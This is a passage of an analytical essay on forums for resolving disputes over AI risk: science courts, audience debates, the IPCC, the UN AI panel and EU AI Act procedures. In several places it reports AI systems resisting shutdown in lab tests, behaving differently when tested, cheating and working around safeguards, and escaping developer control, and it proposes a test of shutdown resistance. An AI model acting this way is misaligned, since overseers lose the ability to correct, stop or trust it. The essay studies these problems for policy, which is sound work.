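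Dorothy Nelkin raised a more practical concern, that people would repeat a finding without its qualifications. In AI this could happen within hours. A finding that one version of a model had passed one set of tests might appear in an advertisement as proof that the company's products are safe. The judges could make this harder by naming the exact version they had considered and giving each finding an expiry date, after which nobody could cite it as current.

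### Who calls the hearing, and who turns up

A hearing can follow fair procedure and still favour the people who called it. In May 2005 the Kansas State Board of Education held a week of hearings on how schools should teach evolution. The board arranged them to bring intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer, into science classes. The leaders of the intelligent design movement attended, but scientists boycotted the hearings because they thought taking part would suggest a serious scientific dispute about evolution.

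By staying away, the scientists left one side's claims largely unanswered in the hearing room, but attending would have helped present a settled question as an open one. Neither choice was good, because the board had controlled the question and meant to control what followed. The same thing could happen with AI if a government that wanted looser rules, or a foundation that wanted tighter ones, called a hearing and picked both teams. A convener with known views could give up some of that control by letting each side choose its own advocates and veto judges.

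Even an honest convener may find that only one side is willing to come. In every trial that Mazur described, the side that was losing the political argument wanted to take part because it hoped a hearing would help. The winning side had to be pushed, since it had little to gain and might weaken its position.

The New York experts who thought the lines were safe helped to improve the list of claims but then refused to debate it, and they were frank about why. One feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments scientific credit they did not deserve. Another said that an untried court might "go wrong", and a third did not want it to contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Some of these reasons were self-interested, but the scientists in Kansas shared the concern about lending credit to a weak argument, and it is sometimes justified.

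Mazur's pattern fits the events of June 2026. Anthropic, whose models were offline, asked for a proper process, while Commerce already had what it wanted and could lose by explaining itself. The positions could easily be reversed in another dispute, because a company earning money from a model has little reason to attend a hearing on whether the model is dangerous.

A forum therefore can't rely on volunteers at the moment of a dispute. Companies and agencies might agree to take part earlier, before they know which of them will be losing. The task force's plan to recruit advocates like contractors would also help, because an advocate could argue for a party that stayed away. But the advocate would not have the absent party's documents, and an organiser could deliberately choose a weak one. Letting the absent party replace its advocate at any time would discourage organisers from doing this,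 and might even persuade the party to attend.

### Leaving the verdict to an audience

A public debate takes fewer resources than a science court because it needs no judges, referee or agreed list of facts. There is also an argument for involving the public. Mazur and colleagues accepted that a science court's finding would probably not change the minds of the adversaries or their supporters, but they expected it to matter to people with an interest in the outcome who had not yet taken a side. Casper argued that if the public took part in policy debates early enough, scientists would not need to judge on its behalf.

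The university hearings drew students, professors and members of the public, and Mazur reports that most of them seemed to find the hearings educational. He gives no measure of what they learned or whether they changed their minds. Organisers of public debates often try to measure changes of mind by asking the audience to vote on a motion before and after the debate. They declare the side that gained more votes the winner.

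The swing between the two votes is a poor measure of how many people changed their minds. Suppose that 1,000 people attend a debate on whether AI threatens human survival, and that 600 of them agree with the motion beforehand and 580 afterwards. The opponents win by a swing of two percentage points. Those totals could mean that 20 people changed their minds, or that 150 abandoned the motion and 130 came round to it, which together is more than a quarter of the audience. To tell the difference, the organisers have to record how each person voted both times.

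The swing also depends on where the audience starts. A side that begins with 90% of the votes can gain at most ten points, while its opponents can gain ninety. A few supporters who understand the scoring can inflate their side's swing by voting against it at first and then switching. A yes-or-no vote misses smaller shifts, such as when someone who votes no both times lowers her estimate of the risk from 40% to 10%. An organiser could fix most of this by asking each person for a probability before and after, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its participants.

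Better measurement would still show only how persuasive the speakers were. The swing would look the same whether the audience moved towards the better evidence or towards the funnier or more famous speaker. For most claims about AI risk, nobody can check which happened, because it will be years before anyone knows whether the claims were right.

Organisers could check whether debates help people to judge technical claims by holding them on claims that someone has already tested. An evaluator could run a comparison like the one in the Fable 5 dispute and keep the result sealed. The audience would vote before and after the two sides argued about what the evaluator had found, and the organisers would then open the result. If audiences usually ended up closer to the right answer than they began, that would be evidence that the format helps. If they moved away from it as often as towards it, a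 swing in votes in a debate about human extinction would deserve no weight. The organisers would have to repeat the exercise with different speakers, and with results that favoured each side about equally often, because a single audience could be right by luck.

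## Running a standing scientific assessment

In a scientific assessment, an appointed panel spends months or years reading the published research, then reports what is known, what is uncertain and where experts disagree. The audience at a public debate has only an hour or two to weigh evidence that most of them have never seen. Two international bodies now conduct such assessments of AI. People often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations created in 1988 and which has had much more time to encounter difficulties.

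### The climate panel's procedure

An IPCC assessment starts with governments, which help decide what the report should cover. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes what happens next. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees, balancing expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, meet repeatedly, and settle their differences by argument instead of voting. Outside reviewers comment in several rounds.

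Authors who still disagree can describe rival interpretations, and the report can include dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. Authors express uncertainty in standard terms with numerical definitions. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

Under this procedure, scientists write the long chapters and remain responsible for their content. Representatives of 195 countries must then approve a shorter summary for policymakers line by line, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Bommasani says scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in climate negotiations, which is a good reason to accept such a slow procedure.

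The summary, the most prominent part of the report, is also where politics can distort the science. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Because the IPCC also publishes the underlying chapters, anyone who suspects this can check the summary against them.

Scientists seeking agreement among themselves may also give little space to less likely, more extreme outcomes, because they agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, acknowledges this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A procedure designed to find agreement will therefore probably be least informative about catastrophe.

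### Two bodies for AI

The older of the two AI bodies produces the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The latest edition came out in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed and together had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

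The United Nations General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* traces the idea to an earlier advisory body and reports that Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members. Shein's (2026) *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) says in a press release that the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

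Governments left the panel's working rules open because they could not agree on a detailed set of principles, according to Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that they instead adopted a vague resolution with no process for writing the rules. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

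| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The United Nations | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes | Authors whom a bureau picks from nominees | Experts working under a chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints for three years |
| Evidence | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Published work that the writers judge to be of high quality | Existing research, including preprints and developers' own reports |
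| Outside review | Several rounds | Comments from the advisory panel and senior advisers (2024 interim edition) | Wider consultation to follow the preliminary report |
| Dissent | Rival views and dissenting comments in the report | Advisers could record dissent (2024 interim edition) | A general disclaimer |
| Final approval | Governments, for the summary | The experts | The panel |
| Time per report | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, but three months for the preliminary report |

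The UN panel's speed led to small errors that an outside reviewer would probably have caught. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and leaves wider consultation with outside experts until later. Its executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but a later chapter gives the figure as roughly 60%, limits it to the United States and dates the comparison to 1940. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

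### How the reports describe loss of control

The UN report's executive summary is fairly cautious about whether people might lose control of AI. It states that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It adds that, in laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

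Almost anyone could sign the first two statements. Even the worried participants and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project could have agreed that reliable methods of control don't exist yet, because that claim leaves open how likely their absence is to lead to disaster.

Later, the report makes two stronger claims without citing research for either. It says that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act, and that present oversight can't manage this adequately. It also repeats that methods of control are underdeveloped, citing only a 2015 paper. That paper can show that researchers noticed the problem early, but not what methods exist in 2026. Readers also can't tell how large the panel thinks the risk is, because "significant" growth could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 5% to 30%.

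The panel reports disagreement much better on economics. It gives forecasts of AI's contribution ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also gives the median from a large survey of economists and other forecasters, and points out that the experts disagree mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how far AI will advance. Productivity and jobs are among the examples it lists of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, but loss of control is not.

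Economists have published many forecasts that a panel can compare, which may explain the difference. But the persuasion tournament had also published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI three years earlier, with the experts at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. Governments would have learned more from those two figures than from "grows significantly".

The International AI Safety Report has stated at least some disagreements more openly. Bommasani cites its 2025 edition for his point that experts disagree most about extreme risks, including loss of control. He also quotes its finding of a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the openness of AI models by marginal risk, the danger that openness adds to what already exists. Experts still disagree about how large that added danger is. Agreeing on a standard is useful because evaluators then know what to measure. Anthropic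 and the Commerce Department had no such agreement in June 2026, when each judged the Fable 5 jailbreak by a different standard.

The 2024 interim edition also included a dissent from Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, who objected that the edition's general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. Readers learned that at least one adviser disagreed, but they had no specific claim to check. The representative could have helped them more by naming a sentence, explaining what was wrong with it and describing the evidence that would change his or her mind.

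The IPCC's standard terms for likelihood would help less with AI than with climate. On its scale, "unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, so the median sceptic and the median worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could both have called extinction by AI unlikely. A panel on AI would need a scale with much finer divisions at the bottom, or could print the probabilities.

Vague wording also changes easily in the retelling. Shein's article led with the conclusion that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The executive summary makes a narrower statement, that nobody can guarantee agents will follow instructions. Neither gives a probability, but readers are likely to find Shein's version more frightening.

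Several panel members have since objected to frightening language about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. They spoke in New York on 21 September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, claimed that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear" was not very helpful. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who chairs the panel with Bengio, complained that people treat AI risk either as certain doom or as nothing much, and said the truth is more nuanced.

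Barral's employer would benefit from a calmer debate, so her remark on its own is weak evidence that the alarm is excessive. Bengio, who has warned about AI risk for years, also objected to shouting, because "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which experts still dispute, but he did not claim that the extrapolations were wrong. His own panel could apply this distinction by labelling its sentences, marking the laboratory tests as known and the growing risk of losing control as extrapolated.

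### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so they were not hostile to the idea. They stressed that they had found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

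Their first complaint is that the report presents a "smoothed" consensus, although the panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. The passages on loss of control support this complaint, but the economic chapter shows that it is too sweeping. They want the panel to publish the threshold at which it counts a view as consensus and to explain what happens to minority views. Without a published threshold, "broad consensus" on a sentence could mean that 25 members agreed with it or that 39 did.

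They also object that the panel has not published its members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Anyone can look up an employer, but shares, consulting fees and research grants are harder to find. Tucker and colleagues describe how other bodies deal with this. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of declarations, the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations.

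A draft of the UN resolution would have required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated. The business group ICC (2025) welcomed the clause, so at least some of industry did not object to the principle. But candidates can disclose interests to the people appointing them without the public seeing the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues want public declarations and a committee that can tell a member to withdraw from a discussion.

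Their third complaint is that the UN report relies heavily on results from AI companies and organisations close to them, even though it warns that these companies largely design the safety tests of their own products. The clearest example is the report's account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic is a main source for that account. Some of the other evidence is more independent than the critics suggest. The estimate of how fast AI agents are improving comes largely from METR, which takes no payment from developers for its assessments. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, itself reported how many more security flaws it had fixed with the help of advanced models.

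The panel could hardly leave out developers' evidence, because nobody else has much of it. For each major claim, the panel could state who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company had checked it. That would take little time, and readers could then decide how much to discount each claim.

Tucker and colleagues also think that the panel gives too much space to catastrophe and too little to the harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the interests of its most prominent members. This is their least convincing point, because the report has long passages on children, surveillance, neglected languages and false information. They are right, though, that the report never explains how the panel chose or ranked its topics.

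The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology industry. The report lists the donors but not the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could connect any donor with a particular finding.

On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation comes from the outlet's own investigation and needs independent confirmation. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. But the public could judge such a claim much more easily if the panel had already published its members' interests and the terms of its funding.

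The report gives the UN's general answer to doubts about the panel's independence. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over the report's content, and the staff who helped draft it answered to the panel on matters of substance. These rules should protect members from direct orders, but they do little about conflicts of interest, such as when a member owns shares in an AI developer or depends for research funding on a donor with strong views about AI.

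Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be before it existed. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. Governments also wanted UN staff to provide only administrative help, and were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although several other UN agencies supply staff. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the office because the office has its own policies to promote.

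### Speed, inclusiveness and political acceptance

After a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could do everything governments wanted. Including more countries makes a report more acceptable but adds topics and slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research improves rigour but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

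Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years on the benefits and risks of AI, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI, continuing the work of the International AI Safety Report under a permanent host. They advised the UN against a purely scientific process because they feared it would dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

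The UN set up something close to what they had advised against. Part of their warning looks wrong so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's report gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. The rest may prove right because no government approved the text, so any government that dislikes a finding can ignore it without contradicting itself.

There is a strong case for reporting annually on what AI can do. The UN report cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would double 10 to 18 times during a six-year IPCC cycle. Even in one year, it would increase three- to eightfold. Evidence about jobs or schooling accumulates more slowly, so a panel could assess it every few years without much loss.

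*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a body that combines scientific and political control. Experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft an annual report. A council of 40 countries could then add footnotes recording its members' dissent, or change the wording by a two-thirds vote. The footnotes are a good idea, because they would show readers who disagrees with which sentence. The votes are riskier, because 27 governments could rewrite a finding they disliked unless the scientists had a veto, as they do at the IPCC.

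Bommasani wants scientists to form a consensus about the evidence as well as collect it. He thinks the International AI Safety Report collects evidence well, but he thought nobody was forming a consensus about it when he wrote. He contributed to the report's 2025 edition, so his praise for it isn't disinterested. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to take on the work of forming a consensus. It would begin with a year-round working group, a category for papers on disputed policy questions, and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

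He would start with technical questions that laws depend on, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a regulator to use, and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its danger. A US executive order once set a reporting threshold at 10^26 calculations, and researchers disagree about whether such thresholds are sensible. A survey of thousands of researchers would show how opinion divides on these questions, while a consensus report from a panel of 40 cannot.

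Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and that many industry employees attend, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Such rules might be enough when the question is whether a test is reliable, where other researchers can check the reasoning. They would reassure fewer people when the question is whether the sponsors' products could cause a catastrophe.

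He also warns that several bodies working in parallel could fragment any consensus, whereas Pouget and colleagues see separate efforts as complementary. More than one body is better for testing claims, because two panels that reach the same conclusion separately provide more evidence than one. But the present two are not very separate, so an official should not count their agreement as two independent opinions. Bengio leads both, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report lists at least four other members of the UN panel as authors. The UN report also cites the 2026 edition for several of its main points, including the warning that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete.

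### Adding a test

The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the International AI Safety Report does the same. When studies conflict, or when nobody has done the right study, the panel and the report can only describe the disagreement. Even a very good description doesn't require either side to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

A panel could add a test to its assessment without running the test itself. It would first find out where its members differ by asking each for anonymous probabilities, as in a Delphi study, and publishing the spread. Members on opposite sides of a large disagreement would then start an adversarial collaboration, and an outside evaluator would run the test. The panel would publish the result beside their predictions in the next edition.

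The laboratory tests of shutdown would be a good first case. Suppose some members think the systems avoided shutdown only because their instructions were confusing, while others think the systems were putting their task ahead of the instruction to stop. The first group might predict that current models will resist a clear instruction in fewer than 1% of trials, and the second that they will resist in more than 10%. In 1,000 trials, the first group would expect fewer than ten cases of resistance and the second more than 100, so chance is unlikely to make one outcome look like the other.

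The UN report warns that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. Frequent resistance would therefore be stronger evidence for the second group than rare resistance would be for the first. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how much weight to give a low rate of resistance, and they might include some trials that look like ordinary work.

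The panel would need money for the evaluator and access to the models, and its mandate provides neither. Members who work for a developer should not help choose which models the evaluator tests. Timing would be less of a problem than at the IPCC, where authors might have moved on before the next report. The General Assembly allows the AI panel to publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, so it could release a result while people were still using the models.

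Members still could not yet test claims about 2100. They could instead name something they expect to see within a few years and record how much it would change their estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants did. Each annual report could then list the predictions whose dates had passed and show which members had revised their views.

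## Choosing a forum and tying its findings to decisions

Governments can ignore a panel even if it publishes its members' predictions and revises them every year. The case for building better forums depends on officials making better decisions when they have better evidence. Climate policy gives this some support, since Bommasani writes that the IPCC's six reports were each closely tied to international policy, such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But this doesn't show that the reports caused the agreements, and he accepts that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists. Gathering evidence also takes time, and officials have to decide what to do meanwhile.

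### Whether to wait for evidence

When experts disagree about a risk because nobody has run the right test, a government can get the test run by paying for research, making companies disclose what they know, or protecting outsiders who examine their models. On this view, disagreement is a reason to gather evidence faster. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues made a similar argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in September 2024. They wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that would test models in the laboratory and track harm after release. They also wanted any "highly committal" policy to meet a high standard of evidence, because a law that misunderstands a risk may do more harm than good.

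Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to publish it or even write it down, so a government that waits for them to volunteer it may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help sway a jury. They point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

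A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a 28% chance of failing, nine successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history shows that people can abuse the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong for AI. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* had business ties that it did not disclose. *A Path* should have disclosed those ties, but they don't refute the argument.

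The two papers differ less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which cost little and produce evidence. Their paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the US and the UK one each, a government institute.

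Commerce's suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a substantive measure, so weak evidence would have counted against it on either view. A rule requiring Commerce to publish its technical evaluation would have been procedural, so it would have needed much less evidence.

Evidence can also arrive too late even when everyone wants it. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who fears an existential catastrophe from AI, says that science, like a court, is slow because it excludes evidence that may be correct but is hard for others to verify. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon emissions would warm the planet, 94 years before the IPCC's first report.

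AI also changes while people are studying it. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tested tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down. Participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI.

The same writer still defends scientific caution, arguing that looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI rules. The post ends with the hope that agreement might form as quickly as the technology develops, because researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents cheating and working around safeguards. This hope seems reasonable for claims about existing models, since each release provides new evidence, but less so for claims about 2100, on which people still disagree widely despite having the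 same examples.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on probability

Sometimes officials can act without knowing whose probability is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic ended with a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe and the median worried participant with 20%. The institute reported that many sceptics still considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

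These are remarks by individuals, and the institute does not report how many others held the same views. The first concerns a risk about eight times as high as the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe. The second describes the group's position better, since the median sceptic put the chance of losing 60% of humanity at 1%.

Such agreement will probably last only while the measures are cheap. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and a government is willing to pay $1 million for each life it expects to save. The most the government should pay for the measure depends on the probability of the catastrophe, as follows.

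| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | 960,000 | $960 billion |
| 1% (median sceptic, if METR finds that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown) | 8 million | $8 trillion |
| 20% (median worried participant) | 160 million | $160 trillion |

Both groups could support audits, incident reports and a well-staffed testing institute. But if a worldwide halt to AI development cost $5 trillion, it would be well worth the money at a 20% risk and far too expensive at 0.12%. Counting future generations would raise every figure in the last column without changing the ratio between them. The gap may be wider than these figures show, because sceptics expect the danger later and may doubt that a halt this decade would remove a tenth of the risk.

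The middle row shows how the two groups could agree on the halt. The median sceptic would reject the halt today, but on these assumptions she should accept it if METR reported those abilities. She gives that finding a 1% chance, so promising now to act on it has an expected cost of only $50 billion. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policies. They argued that people could make progress on it without agreeing how likely each condition was.

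Casper and colleagues found this proposal easy to agree with but too vague to use. Their criticism is fair because a blueprint commits nobody to anything until it specifies the condition, the measure, and who decides whether the condition has occurred.

### Four ways to bind a decision

A trigger fixes a condition and its consequence in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power face stricter rules. The developer can calculate whether a model has crossed the threshold, so there is little room for dispute. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds then in use. Casper and colleagues reply that when crossing a threshold only means registering a model, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. A trigger for withdrawing a model should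 use a more direct measure of harm, such as a score on an agreed scale of severity, and a neutral forum would have to decide the score.

Officials who must reply to a forum's finding can't ignore it, but they still make the decision. The AI Act created a panel of independent experts that can send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI developer and makes their declarations of interests public. Critics of the UN's panel on AI wanted this disclosure from its members too. An alert needs the support of a majority of members, which is 31 when all 60 seats are filled.

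The AI Office must evaluate each alert and then either use its powers or close the alert. It can demand documents, test the model and request corrective measures. Under *Article 90* of the Act, it "may" use these powers after an alert, but it doesn't have to. It must give reasons if it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. Requiring them would make it more awkward to dismiss a warning that might later prove correct.

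Deadlines stop officials from putting off a reply. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, but it can extend that time by asking the panel for more information, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel provides it. A calendar date is harder to extend. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, don't depend on when the standards appear. Companies may have to comply without them, but nobody can delay the rules by drafting the standards slowly, although legislators could postpone the dates again.

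Officials can also act first under a temporary measure that lapses unless someone produces a finding. American drug law works roughly like this. The Attorney General can ban a new drug for two years if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety, and can add a third year while proceedings for a permanent ban are under way. A permanent ban normally requires a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department. Politicians can defeat the purpose by extending the temporary ban themselves, as Congress repeatedly did with a 2018 order on fentanyl-related drugs. If the Fable 5 order had carried an expiry date, Commerce would have had to publish a finding or let the order lapse.

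The EU's arrangements had an early test in 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called a meeting of the expert panel about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then followed the panel's advice and sent requests to Anthropic and OpenAI. Here a forum's advice may have led to a decision, but the new requests covered much the same subjects as those in August, so the advice may have changed little.

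On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen said companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' answers.

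By then about four months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, so a two-week limit on one step does little to speed up the rest. Lawyers and officials also disagreed about whether the Act applied at all. Some lawyers told Punto Informatico that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that it also applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. A forum should settle which cases it can hear before one arises.

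### Matching the forum to the claim

Researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggest that officials ask three questions about any claim: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? These questions also help with choosing a forum, since a forum can only use evidence that exists or can be produced in time.

| Claim | Suitable forum | Time needed | Evidence needed | Likely failure |
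|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployed model's safeguards are inadequate | An outside evaluator, with a referee and a short hearing | Two weeks, if the rules already exist | The model, the reported bypass, and the same tasks run on other models | One side's definition of "adequate" decides the result |
| A stated capability will arrive by 2028 | A panel of forecasters, with a test that opponents design together | Two or three months for the first forecast, then regular updates until the date | Trends in test results, including unpublished ones, and written resolution criteria | Forecasters fall behind events, or the test no longer measures the capability |
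| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | An adversarial collaboration to find cruxes, then a standing assessment that tracks them | About two months to find the cruxes, then years of updates | Conditional forecasts, tests of dangerous abilities, and the arguments connecting them to extinction | A single headline number hides the disagreement |

The first failure can occur even when the regulator has strong legal powers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that developers partly set. Developers also choose what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public list of each developer's choices. An evaluator could use it to tell whether a model had passed a demanding test or an easy one.

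The second claim needs rewording before anyone forecasts it, because "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. AI could improve a great deal during that year, so two forecasters with the same expectations could give very different answers.

For the third claim, officials can use the list of cruxes even without a verdict. They can fund tests that bear on the cruxes and, where a crux would justify costly measures, specify which results would trigger those measures.

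### A two-week procedure for disputed safeguards

The timetable below is the author's illustration of how a forum could handle the first claim, and no agency uses it. It assumes that developers and officials have agreed on a severity scale, a list of qualified evaluators, and funding that neither side controls.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone reports that a safeguard has failed. Officials may restrict the affected function at once, but the restriction expires at the end of day 14. |
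| 2 | A referee lists the facts that both sides accept and the claims they dispute. Each side submits one question. |
| 3 | The referee draws an evaluator from the list by lot. |
| 4 | The evaluator fixes the tasks, the comparison models and the result that would count as serious. |
| 5–10 | The evaluator runs the tests. If a side withholds evidence, the evaluator may assume that it was unfavourable. |
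| 11 | Both sides read a draft, correct errors and mark details that would help attackers. |
| 12 | Each side questions the evaluator and the other side's experts in a private session. |
| 13 | The evaluator publishes a severity score, the reasons for it and any dissent. |
| 14 | The responsible official accepts or rejects the finding in writing. Any longer restriction must cite it. |

The number of tasks matters on day 4. Suppose both sides agree that a bypass is serious if it raises a model's success rate at least ten percentage points above that of a named rival. The evaluator then finds that the model with the bypass completes 40% of the tasks and the rival completes 20%. With 100 independent tasks per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the true difference could be below the agreed level. With 300 tasks per model, the interval runs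 from about 13 to 27 points, entirely above that level.

Six days of testing is short but probably enough for a narrow claim, since computers can run many tasks at once. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had six days, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), but they were answering broader questions and did not publish until more than a month after the attack. An evaluator with two weeks would have to decline broader questions and focus on whether the safeguard had failed and how much the failure increased the danger.

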